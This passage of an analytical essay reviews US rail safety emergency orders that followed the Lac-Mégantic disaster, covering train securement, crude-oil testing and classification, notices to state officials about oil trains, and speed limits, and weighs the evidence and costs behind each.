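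When FRA proposed to keep this design in a permanent regulation, the environmental group Riverkeeper called the agency's position an "abrogation of responsibility." FRA replied that approving every plan would take considerable resources, and that a train parked in a listed place still had to have its brakes properly set. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a train on a hill above a town depends on its brakes much more than one on flat ground in open country. That difference is presumably why FRA wanted the plans.

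FRA decided individual requests for special approval to depart from the order, using the same test of equal safety as in its 2005 order on switches. Violations carried a civil penalty of up to $105,000, nearly four times the 2005 maximum. FRA could also remove an employee from safety-sensitive work if a violation showed the employee was unfit for it, and could seek criminal penalties for knowingly falsifying a required report.

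As in 1996 and 2005, FRA adjusted the order before the compliance date. On August 27 it granted a joint request from the Association of American Railroads, which represents the large freight railroads, and the association for smaller railroads. Workers who were busy moving cars could now leave equipment briefly without calling the dispatcher, provided they had shown that they knew the rules. They still had to set the hand brakes and make a full emergency application of the air brakes.

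### Whether there was an emergency

FRA's legal finding was that "gaps in the regulatory scheme" had created an emergency situation, though the same sentence described the transport of hazardous materials by rail as "extremely safe". In 2011, there were 20 accidents that released hazardous material in about 2.2 million rail shipments, or one for every 110,000. Both statements can be true because an activity with a very low accident rate can still present an emergency if one accident can destroy a town. But FRA needed some reason to think that such an accident was likely enough in the United States to justify skipping the ordinary process.

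FRA's evidence on that point was uneven. The accident that prompted the order happened in Canada, under Canadian rules. FRA responded that freight railroads operate similarly on both sides of the border and that several do business in both countries. MMA was a US company with about 510 miles of track in Maine, Vermont and Quebec. But the order cited no runaway of a parked hazardous-materials train in the United States. In it, FRA described four ethanol derailments since 2009 and acknowledged that none involved a runaway. The order also described four older accidents, including Graniteville, and FRA later acknowledged that these were not runaways either.

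The growth in oil traffic was better evidence. According to the order, US railroads carried about 65,600 carloads of crude oil in 2011 and about 257,450 in 2012. If the chance of a runaway per carload stayed the same, the expected number of oil-train runaways would have nearly quadrupled in a year. This helps explain how leaving trains unattended, which railroads had tolerated for years, could become an emergency even if they did it no more often than before.

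FRA also reported that its inspectors had recorded nearly 4,950 securement defects since January 2010, or about 1,483 a year. It did not give the number of inspections, so readers cannot calculate how often crews failed to secure trains properly. It also did not break the defects down by year, railroad, cargo or seriousness. They could have been concentrated in a few badly run companies, and many may have involved harmless freight in yards. But FRA could inspect only a small percentage of trains, so the true number of defects was surely much higher.

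FRA published more useful figures two years later in its rule *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015). From January 2010 to May 2014, railroads reported about 264 accidents and incidents caused by securement errors, or roughly 60 a year. About 98 of them involved equipment marked as carrying hazardous materials. These errors caused about 3 percent of all reported accidents. The 2013 order had given only their share of accidents caused by human error. The later figures make a better case for an industry-wide order because they show that runaways and similar accidents happened regularly in the United States, even if most did little harm.

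One could still argue that the real problem was MMA, and that FRA restricted every railroad because of one company's failings. The TSB's report gives this view a good deal of support. MMA wrote a safety management system in 2002 but did not start using it until 2010. It never conducted an internal audit, and in 2013 it let the engineer take requalification exams at home. Some other railways had stricter rules for steep track. Canadian National (CN) told crews in mountain territory to make every effort not to park on grades above 0.75 percent. If they had no choice, they had to set hand brakes on 25 to 40 percent of the train, depending on the grade, which for 72 cars is 18 to 29 hand brakes.

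But CN's ordinary rules were much looser. The usual minimum was one hand brake for every ten cars plus one more, capped at five, though crews had to add more if the test failed. CN also let crews leave a train on the main track with a single hand brake if a locomotive was running and all the air brakes were on. This was safer than what happened at Nantes, because the air brakes on every car were applied, but it also depended on air pressure. MMA was unusually careless, but one of the continent's best-known railways allowed a practice similar to the one that made MMA's carelessness deadly.

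Another objection is that US rules already covered the main error. Since 2001 FRA had prohibited railroads from relying on air brakes to hold an unattended train on a slope, and had required them to verify that the hand brakes were sufficient. FRA believed this regulation substantially reduced the danger when crews followed it, so if they were not following it, the obvious remedy was stricter enforcement. FRA's best answer is that it had too few inspectors for that, and the order made railroads check their own crews by involving a second person every time. FRA later said the order's main purpose was to improve compliance with the existing rules. The old regulation also did not cover which places were suitable for parking a dangerous train.

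The emergency finding was defensible, because the possible harm was enormous and traffic was growing quickly. But it was less well documented than the 2005 finding, for which FRA could list nine US accidents of the same kind in a single year. FRA did not establish how likely a disastrous runaway was on US track, though it probably could have said more about this with data it already had.

### The burden, and the 2015 rule

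FRA estimated that the order would apply to 655 railroads and take them about 1.98 million hours a year, nearly 19 times the estimate for the 2005 order on switches. The average is about 3,000 hours per railroad, although the largest companies must have accounted for most of the total.

The advisory committee met on August 29, 2013, before the compliance date, and gave the work to a group of railroads, unions, agencies and others. Unlike the committee that failed to agree on switches, this one approved recommendations by April 2014. FRA proposed a rule that September and published the final rule in August 2015. The rule took effect on October 5, and FRA rescinded the order the same day, after 26 months. The main changes were as follows.

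| | Emergency Order 28 (2013) | Securement rule (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo that is poisonous to inhale | Five or more tank cars | One tank car |
| Oil, ethanol and other listed cargo | 20 or more cars or portable tanks | 20 or more tank cars or portable tanks |
| Written plan for parking places | Required outside yards | Required, except in yards or directly beside them |
| Confirmation by a second qualified person | Required | Required |
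| Dispatcher's written record | Required | Dropped |
| Review of hand-brake procedures | Required | Dropped, because FRA believed railroads had done it |
| Cab security | Lock the cab or remove the reverser | Working exterior locks on locomotives left unattended outside yards |
| Briefings, and inspection after emergency responders | Required | Required |

The lower threshold for poisonous cargo changed little for the large railroads, which had already chosen to apply the order to trains with a single such car. FRA also clarified that crews must set at least one hand brake on unattended equipment in nearly all cases. It deleted the words "on a grade" from the old ban on relying on air brakes, because some people had taken them to mean that hand brakes were unnecessary on level track.

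The most disputed change was the removal of the dispatcher's record. The NTSB, state agencies in New York and California, Riverkeeper and a freight-car association wanted to keep it. FRA argued that the conversation between two employees provided the protection, and that an inspector could interview both of them later. It had used similar reasoning when it dropped the switch form in 2008. This time the NTSB disagreed, because the next crew could learn from a record how the train had been left. The NTSB also complained that FRA had cited its experience with the order without providing any data. This criticism seems fair, since a written record would have been the easiest way to learn whether the conversations were taking place.

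FRA's 2015 rule appeared to save money mostly because FRA measured it against its own emergency order, which had never included a comparison of costs and benefits. FRA estimated that the rule would cost about $87,000 over 20 years and produce about $1.16 million in benefits, both discounted at 7 percent a year. About $983,000 of the benefits came from no longer keeping the dispatcher's records, and the rest from less vandalism. FRA did not assign any value to preventing a runaway.

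The saving is also hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of the order's burden. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $983,000 in discounted savings comes to roughly $93,000 a year, or less than five cents for each of the 1.98 million hours. Either keeping the records was a tiny part of the work, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

Neither the order nor the rule required a physical barrier against runaways. BLET suggested derails, but FRA was not convinced that they were the safest method. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) disagreed, and in August 2014 it recommended that Canada require additional physical defenses. A portable derail weighs about 40 pounds, and a wedge for the leading wheels can weigh as little as 20. Either might have stopped the train at Nantes despite any mistakes people had made with its brakes. In March 2026 the TSB still rated Canada's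 response as only "Satisfactory in Part", according to its *TSB Recommendation R14-04* page.

### Runaway trains before and after

The figures on US securement accidents cannot show whether Emergency Order 28 worked. FRA's total of 264 accidents covers January 2010 to May 2014, so it combines more than three years before the order with about nine months under it.

Canada has a longer record, in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation occurrences in 2025*. Accidents involving uncontrolled movements of rail equipment rose from 41 in 2015 to 63 in 2019, then fell to 24 in 2025. They averaged about 46 a year from 2015 to 2019 and 30 a year from 2020 to 2025. Main-track traffic was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2015, so less traffic does not explain the drop. Total rail accidents fell by about 20 percent over the decade, compared with 41 percent for accidents involving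 uncontrolled movements.

In October 2025 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2025) removed uncontrolled movements from its Watchlist of safety concerns. It credited "meaningful steps" by Transport Canada and the industry.

These numbers are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about the effect of the 2013 emergency measures. The series starts two years after Canada's directive, so it has no baseline from before the accident. The worst year came six years after the directive, and most of the decline came after that, which suggests later causes. The TSB also counts many kinds of uncontrolled movement, including some caused by vandalism, and warns that small totals and large swings from year to year make trends hard to identify.

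The absence of another Lac-Mégantic also does not show whether the order worked, because disasters on that scale are rare. Suppose the United States could have expected one every 20 years without any new rules. Even if the order had done nothing, the chance of having no such disaster during its 26 months would have been about 90 percent.

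## The 2014 order on testing and classifying crude oil

Emergency Order 28 changed how railroads parked oil trains but did not address the oil, which had reached Lac-Mégantic with too low a danger rating. On February 25, 2014, Secretary of Transportation Anthony Foxx issued an emergency order on how companies test and classify crude oil before shipping it by rail. He used the 2005 hazardous-cargo power, which covers shippers as well as railroads. Nine days later, he replaced the order with a more lenient version, which stayed in force until July 2015.

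### How crude oil gets its danger rating

A shipper has to classify hazardous cargo before offering it for transport. Most crude oil is a Class 3 flammable liquid, which the shipper assigns to a packing group from I (the greatest danger) to III (the least). Two measurements determine the group, as PHMSA explained in its May 2015 rule on oil trains. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite in air, and the initial boiling point is the temperature at which it begins to boil.

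Under section 173.121 of the hazardous-materials rules, a flammable liquid that begins to boil at 95°F or below belongs in group I, whatever its flash point. A liquid that begins to boil at a higher temperature belongs in group II if its flash point is below 73°F, and in group III if it is between 73°F and 140°F.

Crude oil is harder to classify than a manufactured product because its properties vary with region, season and extraction method. Terminals also blend oil from different wells, and a single storage tank beside the railroad may hold hundreds of truckloads, so a test at one well may be a poor guide to the oil loaded onto the train.

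The packing group helps determine which tank car a shipper may use. The DOT-111, the usual car for crude oil, was legal for all three groups. Some weaker cars, built to Association of American Railroads (AAR) specifications, were legal only for less dangerous liquids. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2014) identified two such types and noted that a group III liquid could travel in them only if its flash point was above 100°F. Crude oil with a flash point of 85°F was in group III but therefore still needed the same kind of car as group II.

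Shippers and carriers of oil in groups I and II also need a security plan, according to JD Supra's *US DOT Emergency Order Impacts Crude*. The oil's group also appears on the shipping papers that firefighters consult after an accident. The U.S. Department of Transportation warned in a press release, *DOT Issues Emergency Order Requiring Stricter Standards to Transport Crude Oil* (2014), that a wrong classification could lead first responders to follow the wrong protocol. This risk was limited because crude oil has the same identification number, UN 1267, in every group. Firefighters could still learn that a train carried crude oil, but not how easily it would ignite.

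The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Amended and Restated Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014) gives an example of how a classification error could affect the choice of car. A shipper was shipping its oil as group III, although information it gave FRA showed that the oil had a flash point of 68°F. Group III requires a flash point of at least 73°F, so the oil belonged in group II or, if it began to boil at 95°F or below, in group I. The order put it in group I without giving a boiling point, but a flash point alone cannot justify that classification. On a 70°F day, a leak could have produced vapor that a spark would ignite. The shipper was also using AAR cars without the safety features required for such oil. If these were the types the blog identified, the oil's flash point was at least 32 degrees too low for them.

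### The first version and the refiners' objections

The February order, which took effect at once, required shippers to test crude oil and classify it properly before offering it for rail transport. It also barred anyone from shipping crude oil as group III, even if tests showed that it belonged there.

The testing requirement caused most of the trouble. Mondaq's *Not Just Bakken* quoted a clause under which a shipper had to test a sample of a bulk quantity "prior to offering that bulk quantity" for transport, which seemed to require a new test for every trainload. The tests had to cover flash point, boiling point, corrosion of steel and aluminum, sulfur compounds, flammable gases and vapor pressure (how strongly a liquid tends to evaporate), and shippers had to keep records of the results. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Transportation Issues Emergency Order Requiring Additional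 Testing* (2014) criticized the order for not explaining how many samples to take or how often to repeat the tests.

There was some confusion about who had to comply. DOT's press release began by describing a duty to test oil from the Bakken, a shale formation centered on North Dakota that supplied much of the oil moving by rail, but the order covered crude oil from anywhere. Chemical Facility Security News learned of the order from the trade press and found that it was not yet in the *Federal Register* or on the FRA and PHMSA websites. This was a serious gap because an industry-wide order depends on publication to reach the firms that must comply.

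The refiners' trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), objected on the day of the order. Its president, Charles Drevna, said the order left the required frequency of testing unclear and could disrupt deliveries to refineries, according to Oil & Gas Journal. He also wanted DOT to publish the results of its own oil sampling, which it was keeping private. That request had some merit. *DOT emergency order covers Bakken crude transportation by rail* (Snow, 2014) reported that AFPM had spent the previous month gathering data from its members at PHMSA's request.

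Two days later AFPM asked Foxx in a letter to modify the order. It argued that testing before each shipment went far beyond the existing rules and that companies had received no advance notice (McAleavey, 2014, *Crude by rail emergency order*). Companies did most of their testing at or near the well, but the February order seemed to require it at the loading point, where trains might have to wait for laboratory results.

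### What changed on March 6

Foxx's amended order replaced the first one completely. The main differences were as follows.

| | Order of February 25 | Order of March 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Everyone who offered crude oil for transport in rail tank cars, or carried it | The same firms, with an express statement that the order did not cover trucks |
| Required tests | Flash point, boiling point, corrosion, sulfur compounds, flammable gases and vapor pressure | Flash point and boiling point, plus any others a shipper needed to classify its oil |
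| Frequency | Apparently a test of every bulk quantity before shipment | No fixed interval, but recent and frequent enough to represent the oil being shipped |
| Existing data | No clear permission to rely on it | Allowed if the shipper was reasonably certain that it still represented the oil |
| Records of tests | Required | No express requirement |
| Group III oil | Shippers had to designate it as group I or II | Shippers had to follow the transport rules for group I or II, but could still describe it as group III |
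| Relabeling | No express ban | Banned if the shipper intended to evade the order |

The drafting was still inconsistent. One sentence addressed the amended order only to those who offer oil for transport, but the caption and the binding section also included those who carry it. Railroads probably had to comply too. Testing was the shipper's job, so a railroad's main duty was presumably not to move group III oil in a car the order prohibited.

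The change to group III was sensible. As STARS HazMat's *Amendment to Emergency Prohibition Order from 02/25/2014* (2014) pointed out, the first version seemed to require shippers to write group I or II on the shipping papers even when the oil was in group III. That would have created inaccurate labels, which the order was meant to stop. The amendment required stronger packaging but let shippers describe the oil correctly on the papers.

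The new clause on relabeling closed a loophole. The order applied only to oil shipped as UN 1267, so a company could have tried to avoid it by shipping the same oil under another name and number, such as UN 1993, a general entry for flammable liquids that have no entry of their own. The clause prohibited companies that "ordinarily" shipped oil as UN 1267 from reclassifying it "with the intent to circumvent" the order, but they could still correct an honest mistake.

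But the government would have had to prove intent, and a new company with no history of using UN 1267 could argue that the clause did not apply to it. Transport Canada had taken a simpler approach in October 2013 and issued a directive that covered both numbers. The directive was also clearer about old data. Anyone who had not tested their crude oil since July 7, 2013, the day after Lac-Mégantic, had to test it immediately and ship it as group I until they had. This gave companies a definite date and a strong reason to test quickly, which the US phrase "reasonable, recent past" did not. But the US wording was better suited to oil whose properties change, because a single test after July 2013 would not stay accurate forever.

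The amendment partly met AFPM's objections. It removed the apparent duty to test every shipment, which also eased the worry about supply. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Transportation Issues Superseding Amended Emergency Order* (2014) described this change as a more reasonable balance, and AFPM welcomed it. But companies still had to decide how often to test, and could learn from an inspector that they had not tested often enough. Foxx did not release the sampling data with the amendment. PHMSA published a summary in July, almost five months after AFPM's request.

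The uncertainty mattered more because of the threatened penalties. The amended order warned of fines of up to $175,000 per violation per day, but that maximum applied only to violations that caused serious harm. The maximum for other violations was $75,000. The order also mentioned prison terms of up to ten years without explaining that the ten-year maximum applied only if someone died or was injured. A company that tested too rarely but caused no accident faced much lighter penalties than the order implied.

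### Whether misclassified oil was an imminent hazard

Foxx had to find an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood that serious harm would occur before a formal proceeding could end. The amended order argued that shippers were classifying oil from groups I and II as group III, which could lead them to use the wrong tank cars and give firefighters the wrong information. Its evidence began with recent accidents.

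On November 8, 2013, a 90-car train of North Dakota crude derailed in a rural area near Aliceville, Alabama. More than 20 cars left the track, and the oil in at least 11 caught fire. Nobody reported an injury, but oil reached a wetland, and the damage was estimated at $3.9 million.

On December 30, a grain train derailed near Casselton, North Dakota, and one of its cars blocked the neighboring track. An oil train slowed but hit the car. The oil train's front locomotives and first 21 cars derailed, and 18 of the derailed tank cars ruptured. About 400,000 gallons of oil escaped, and the fire and explosion forced about 1,400 people to evacuate. FRA put the damage at $8 million.

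These accidents showed that trains full of crude oil were dangerous, but not that misclassification was, because the order did not allege that either train's oil was in the wrong group. The order also cited a State Department projection of 49 more injuries and six more deaths a year if oil traveled by rail because a proposed pipeline was not available. That projection does not show that misclassification was dangerous either, because it concerned the amount of rail traffic, which better testing would not have reduced.

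Lac-Mégantic was the only accident in the order with a known classification error. Canadian authorities tested oil from nine undamaged tank cars and found that the shipper should have assigned it to group II, not group III. The correct rating would have given firefighters better information, but it would not have required different tank cars, because the train's DOT-111 cars were legal for both groups.

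The other evidence came from Operation Classification, a program that PHMSA and FRA started in August 2013. Investigators made unannounced visits and sampled oil bound for trains. According to the order, shippers had assigned some of this oil to a less dangerous group than the rules required, and PHMSA had proposed $93,000 in penalties. This was only slightly more than the maximum for one violation that harmed nobody.

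The order did not give the number of samples or errors, so a reader could not tell whether misclassification was common. PHMSA's deputy administrator later told Congress that investigators had collected 47 samples between August and November 2013 (Butters, 2014, in *Bakken Petroleum*). DOT could therefore have published at least a rough error rate with the order.

FRA's audits of loading terminals revealed more about the cause. Many shippers classified oil from a safety data sheet, a standard document on a product's hazards. They often got the sheet from the customer receiving the oil and did not check its figures. Some sheets relied on old tests, and many gave ranges that crossed the line between packing groups. A shipper with such a sheet could only guess the correct group.

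This evidence establishes ordinary non-compliance fairly well. It is weaker on imminent hazard, because the order needed to show how much the classification error added to the harm a derailed oil train would do anyway. Oil shipped in a DOT-111 would usually have travelled in the same type of car under a different packing group, and that car offered little protection. PHMSA later cited the NTSB's finding that DOT-111s could almost always be expected to breach in a pileup.

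DOT's best argument for requiring tests was that it did not yet know how dangerous the oil was, and the order acknowledged that some properties of Bakken crude were still unknown. If shippers were loading millions of gallons without reliable tests, requiring tests was a modest way to find out whether the packaging was adequate. The regulations already required proper classification, but the order made it much harder for a company to defend relying on an old data sheet.

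The rule on group III also reduced the risk from classification errors. If all crude oil had to travel in cars suitable for group II, a shipper who mistook group II oil for group III would not put it in a weaker car. Companies could still use the DOT-111, which limited the cost, though the order ruled out other cars commonly used for group III crude, according to National Law Review. The rule also restricted companies whose oil really was in group III. Unlike FRA's orders of 2005 and 2013, this one did not allow special approval for equally safe alternatives. A company with excellent test results could have argued that the restriction went further than necessary to abate the hazard from its oil.

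The order showed convincingly that oil trains were dangerous and that some shippers were careless, but it did little to link the carelessness to the danger. A reviewer might still have upheld the finding, since the testing requirement was mild and the possible harm was very large. The order would have been harder to defend than FRA's 2005 order on switches, which addressed a practice that had caused each of the accidents.

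### Later research on oil and fire

The packing groups measure how easily a liquid ignites. They do not directly measure how large or hot a fire will be, and a derailment produces plenty of sparks and hot metal that can ignite the oil. The case for the order therefore depends partly on whether more volatile oil, which evaporates more readily, also causes a worse fire. Before 1990, US rules took vapor pressure into account and required some flammable liquids to travel in pressure cars, which are built to hold compressed gas. By 2014, the packing groups no longer took vapor pressure into account.

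After the first 47 samples, PHMSA investigators took 88 more between February and May 2014. Butters testified that most of the Bakken oil had the characteristics of group I or II, most often group I. But its gas content, flash point, boiling point and vapor pressure were normal for a light crude oil, though it was more volatile than heavy crudes. AFPM's survey had reached the same conclusion, and API, the oil industry's main trade association, later quoted PHMSA's finding in comments to the agency.

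Butters also said that the current classification of Bakken oil appeared to be "appropriate" under the existing rules. This seems to conflict with the order's account of continuing misclassification. Shippers may have improved after the order, since investigators took most of the samples in a period that began around the time Foxx issued it. Or Butters may have meant only that Class 3 was the right class for the oil. The testimony included no comparison of error rates before and after the order, which would have been the most useful evidence of whether the order worked.

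The tests also had technical weaknesses. Investigators took nearly all the samples in open containers, which let some dissolved gas escape and could make the oil seem less volatile than it was. Only four of the 88 later samples came from closed cylinders. PHMSA's method for measuring the initial boiling point was designed for refined fuels, not for liquids with much heavy residue, which crude oil often has. Because the boundary between groups I and II depends on the initial boiling point, even a conscientious shipper could have had trouble classifying oil near that boundary.

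The US government and Transport Canada then sponsored research at Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia's 2015 literature review found that no single property, such as flash point or vapor pressure, determined how likely or severe a crude oil fire would be, and that the circumstances of the accident also mattered. In experiments published in 2019, Sandia researchers burned three crude oils with different vapor pressures, both in pools and as fireballs. The oils burned similarly, and vapor pressure had no statistically significant effect on the heat hazard.

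These results weaken the idea that Bakken oil caused worse fires because it was unusually volatile, but they do not settle the question for every crude. The experiments tested only three oils, in fires much smaller than the one at Lac-Mégantic, and compared vapor pressures rather than packing groups. Canada's TSB had also listed the oil's high volatility among the likely reasons for the size of the Lac-Mégantic fire, along with its low viscosity and how much oil spilled and how fast. A reasonable reading is that volatility affects how readily spilled oil catches fire, but the amount of oil matters more once it is burning. If so, stronger cars and slower trains would prevent more harm than assigning packing groups more accurately.

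Three derailments in 2015 fit that view. They happened while the order was in force, at Mount Carbon, West Virginia; Galena, Illinois; and Dubuque, Iowa. In each, tank cars of a newer, better-protected DOT-111 design still released hazardous materials.

### How the order ended

Companies had until March 17, 2014, to petition for review of the first order. The amended order started a new 20-day period that ended on March 26. It is unclear whether any company filed a petition. AFPM got much of what it wanted through a letter. The formal process suited its complaint poorly because a petition had to identify facts disputing that an imminent hazard existed, and AFPM mainly objected to unclear and excessive testing. As with FRA's earlier orders, the useful corrections came from informal contact soon after the order appeared.

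The order had no expiry date. In its May 2015 rule on tank cars, speed and other protections for oil trains, PHMSA stated that the new testing requirements would supersede the order when the rule took effect on July 7, 2015. By then the order, including its first version, had been in force for a little over 16 months. Under its terms, the Secretary would issue a rescission order when a regulation replaced it, but there seems to have been no separate rescission.

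The 2015 rule required shippers of crude oil and other unrefined petroleum products to write a sampling and testing program, certify that it was in place and show it to DOT on request. The program had to cover sampling methods, quality control and the reasons for any changes to it. This restored the written records that the March amendment had dropped. PHMSA estimated the cost at $18.9 million over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent a year, and calculated that the requirement would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 1.29 percent. It did not show that better classification would reduce the risk that much. PHMSA stated that it had not used its oil sampling data in developing the rule.

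The rule still set no fixed interval for testing. Shippers had to test often enough to account for "any appreciable variability" in the oil, so they still had to answer AFPM's first question themselves. An industry standard that API completed in September 2014, with PHMSA's input, gave them criteria for doing so. The 2015 rule also kept group III as a category for flammable liquids, with its own deadline for upgrading tank cars. The emergency restriction on group III oil appears to have lapsed with the order.

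## The 2014 notification order and the 2015 speed limit for oil trains

On April 30, 2014, about two months after the order on testing, a CSX train with 105 tank cars of crude oil derailed in Lynchburg, Virginia. Seventeen cars left the track, one broke open, and the oil caught fire. About 350 people evacuated, and up to 30,000 gallons spilled into the James River. A week later, Secretary Foxx issued another emergency order under the hazardous-cargo power. It let oil trains keep running but required railroads to tell state officials about them. In April 2015, FRA's Emergency Order 30 also let the trains keep running but limited their speed in large cities.

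### What railroads had to report

Local firefighters and police usually reach a derailment before anyone from the railroad or the federal government. Foxx warned in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* of May 7, 2014, that these responders might not know large trains of Bakken oil passed through their area until one had an accident.

The order covered every railroad that carried 1,000,000 gallons or more of Bakken crude in a single train. A typical tank car holds 30,000 gallons, so the threshold was about 35 cars, allowing for some not being completely full. The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) took the figure partly from water-pollution law, where it determines which onshore oil facilities need a detailed spill plan. DOT also noted that the trains in the recent accidents all had more than 70 cars. The threshold was easy to apply, but DOT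 did not base it on how large a fire a local fire department could handle. A 30-car train was exempt, although it could carry more than twice the 400,000 gallons that escaped at Casselton.

Railroads had 30 days to write to the emergency response commission of each state where they ran these trains. The commissions oversee local planning for chemical accidents. In each notice, the railroad had to estimate how many of the trains would pass through each county per week, list their routes, describe the oil, explain how to respond to a spill or fire, and name a contact at the railroad for responders. It had to send an update before the weekly number of trains in a county rose or fell by 25 percent or more, such as from four to five.

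A railroad that missed the deadline in a state could not run such trains there until it sent the notice. The ban was probably a bigger threat than a fine, because a railroad that could not cross North Dakota would lose much of its Bakken business. It also helped bring the reporting duty under a statute that authorizes prohibitions.

Foxx identified the imminent hazard as a pattern of spills and fires involving Bakken oil. A notice could not prevent a derailment, so it could reduce the hazard only by helping responders limit the damage. A fire chief who saw an estimate of weekly traffic might buy foam or hold a drill, but would not know from it when the next train was due. The order also bound only railroads, which had to help the state commissions pass the information on. It did not require the commissions to share the information with local fire departments.

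DOT limited the order to Bakken oil because Bakken trains had been involved in the recent accidents and it did not want to burden lower-risk traffic. This limit is harder to understand, since a town also needs to prepare for a long train of ethanol or other crude oil, and later research at Sandia found little difference in how three crude oils burned. An estimate of weekly traffic takes little work to prepare, so DOT could have covered every large train of flammable liquid without much extra burden.

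### The dispute over secrecy

Before the first notices were due in June 2014, railroads began asking states to keep the notices secret. According to Grist's *When cranky crude rides the rails, who should know*, BNSF, Union Pacific and CSX wanted states to promise to use the information only for emergency planning and response. A CSX spokesperson indicated that the company would stop providing the information to states that did not sign within 30 days.

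The order required the notices unconditionally and did not allow a railroad to withhold one for this reason. But DOT soon undercut its own order by publishing answers to common questions, which said that railroads could require reasonable confidentiality agreements before providing the information. DOT added that the notices were for people with a "need-to-know", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Asking An Agency to Make A Silk Purse*.

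States disagreed about whether to withhold the notices. Wyoming signed an agreement with Union Pacific, Inside Energy reported. Wisconsin, Montana, Illinois, North Dakota, Idaho and Washington had declined to sign by early June, according to the Associated Press, and officials in Virginia planned to make the information public. Some states soon changed course. One report in late June listed California among the states withholding the notices, but by late July California had released them to people who asked, according to Route Fifty (2014).

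The news company McClatchy filed public-records requests in about 30 states (Tate, 2015, *Held up in court for a year, Maryland oil train reports outdated*). Most states released the notices, though Pennsylvania and Texas did so only after McClatchy appealed, according to Governing.

Maryland was the only state that railroads sued after it decided to release the notices. A state official had signed a confidentiality agreement, but lawyers for the state's environment department said the official had no authority to override the public-records law. Norfolk Southern sued on July 23, 2014, and CSX the next day. They argued that releasing the notices would reveal confidential business information and create a security risk.

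In August 2015 a Baltimore judge ruled against both companies. The judge said much of the information was already public and found "no likelihood" that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm, according to Oil & Gas Journal. E&E News (2015) reported that CSX decided not to appeal. The records showed that CSX ran one to five large oil trains a week through Baltimore and eight counties, and that Norfolk Southern ran up to 16 a week through Cecil County, according to WMAR's *Oil shipments by rail made public in Maryland*. The records were badly out of date by the time McClatchy received them, after a wait of about 15 months.

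The railroads' case for secrecy was weak. The notices gave weekly estimates, with no departure times or customer names, and anyone living beside the track could count the trains. Other states had published the notices, and in October 2014 FRA observed that the railroads' trade associations had not documented any resulting harm. FRA concluded that federal law did not protect the information as security-sensitive or commercially sensitive, though a state's own law might.

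Because the notices went to state commissions, each state's public-records law determined who could see them. A coalition of conservation groups that included Earthjustice urged DOT to collect the notices itself and post them online, arguing that it made little sense for the public to know what a train was carrying in one state but not in the next. A single federal collection would have been simpler, but the notices might not have stayed public. In 2014, when a company was required to give the government business information, federal law generally protected that information only if disclosure would cause competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to get. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in 2019, which could have made it easier for railroads to keep the notices secret if DOT held them.

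### How the notices became law

PHMSA proposed in August 2014 to make the notices permanent, but its final rule of May 2015 instead extended an existing requirement that railroads give a contact's name and phone number to fusion centers, where several levels of government share intelligence on crime and terrorism. PHMSA maintained that this matched the intent of the order, but it would have ended the automatic notices, and local officials who wanted to know about oil trains would have had to ask the railroad. PHMSA wanted to avoid the security and business effects of wide publicity, although FRA had found no evidence of harm seven months earlier.

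Under the new rule, the emergency order was due to expire on March 31, 2016. Members of Congress, local officials and emergency responders objected. On May 28, 2015, less than three weeks after publishing the rule, PHMSA announced that the order would stay in force indefinitely while it reconsidered.

Congress settled the main question in December 2015 with the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act. Section 7302 directed DOT to require notices to state commissions about "high-hazard flammable trains", a category that includes large trains carrying ethanol or any kind of crude oil. It also required the commissions to share the notices with local emergency agencies that asked for them. These provisions closed two gaps in the order. For emergencies, the Act called for a separate system to give fusion centers real-time data on the cargo in each car of a train carrying hazardous materials.

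The same section required DOT to establish "security and confidentiality protections" for both kinds of information. PHMSA did very little to protect the weekly estimates. In its February 2019 rule, it told railroads to mark anything they considered confidential, which they were already free to do, and left each state to decide whether its own law allowed disclosure.

Union Pacific challenged the rule and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit in *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration* (2020). The company argued that competitors could use the county estimates to identify and poach its customers. The majority answered that the company had offered no evidence, and could at least have tested whether anyone could identify a customer from the estimates. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that Congress had already decided the information deserved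 federal protection, so Union Pacific did not have to prove harm. The dissent seems closer to the text of the statute, since PHMSA left the decision about disclosure to the states. But the majority was right that nobody had shown disclosure would do harm.

The order had produced its first notices within about a month. PHMSA took almost five years to replace it with a regulation.

### The voluntary speed limit and Emergency Order 30

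Large railroads had accepted a speed limit for oil trains before DOT required one. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Letter to the Association of American Railroads* (2014), dated February 21, Foxx listed commitments that the AAR and its members had said they were willing to make. From July 1, 2014, trains with 20 or more tank cars of crude oil would go no faster than 40 mph in high-threat urban areas if at least one car was an older DOT-111. The limit elsewhere was 50 mph. The Transportation Security Administration designates high-threat urban areas, which consist of major cities and a 10-mile buffer, and there were 46 of them according to SMART Union. Railroads also promised extra track inspections and about $5 million for training emergency responders.

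All of the largest railroads had signed by May 2014. But the agreement did not bind railroads that did not sign, it set no penalties, and the AAR could end it on 90 days' notice. It also did not cover ethanol, and its urban speed limit did not apply to trains made up only of newer DOT-111 tank cars built to an industry standard called CPC-1232, which had thicker shells and partial shields at the ends.

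The three derailments of early 2015 exposed the last two gaps. The train at Dubuque carried ethanol, and all the tank cars in the accidents at Mount Carbon and Galena were CPC-1232s, so the agreement's urban speed limit would not have applied to any of these trains, even in a high-threat city.

FRA responded with Emergency Order 30, the *Emergency Order Establishing a Maximum Operating Speed of 40 mph* (2015), which DOT announced on April 17. FRA issued it under its emergency power over railroads and gave companies until April 24 to comply fully. The order covered trains with 20 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid in a continuous block, or 35 or more in total, if at least one was a DOT-111 of either kind. The three versions of the speed limit compare as follows.

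| | Voluntary agreement (2014) | Emergency Order 30 (April 2015) | PHMSA rule (July 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Those that signed | All | All |
| Cargo | Crude oil | Flammable liquids, mainly crude oil and ethanol | Flammable liquids, mainly crude oil and ethanol |
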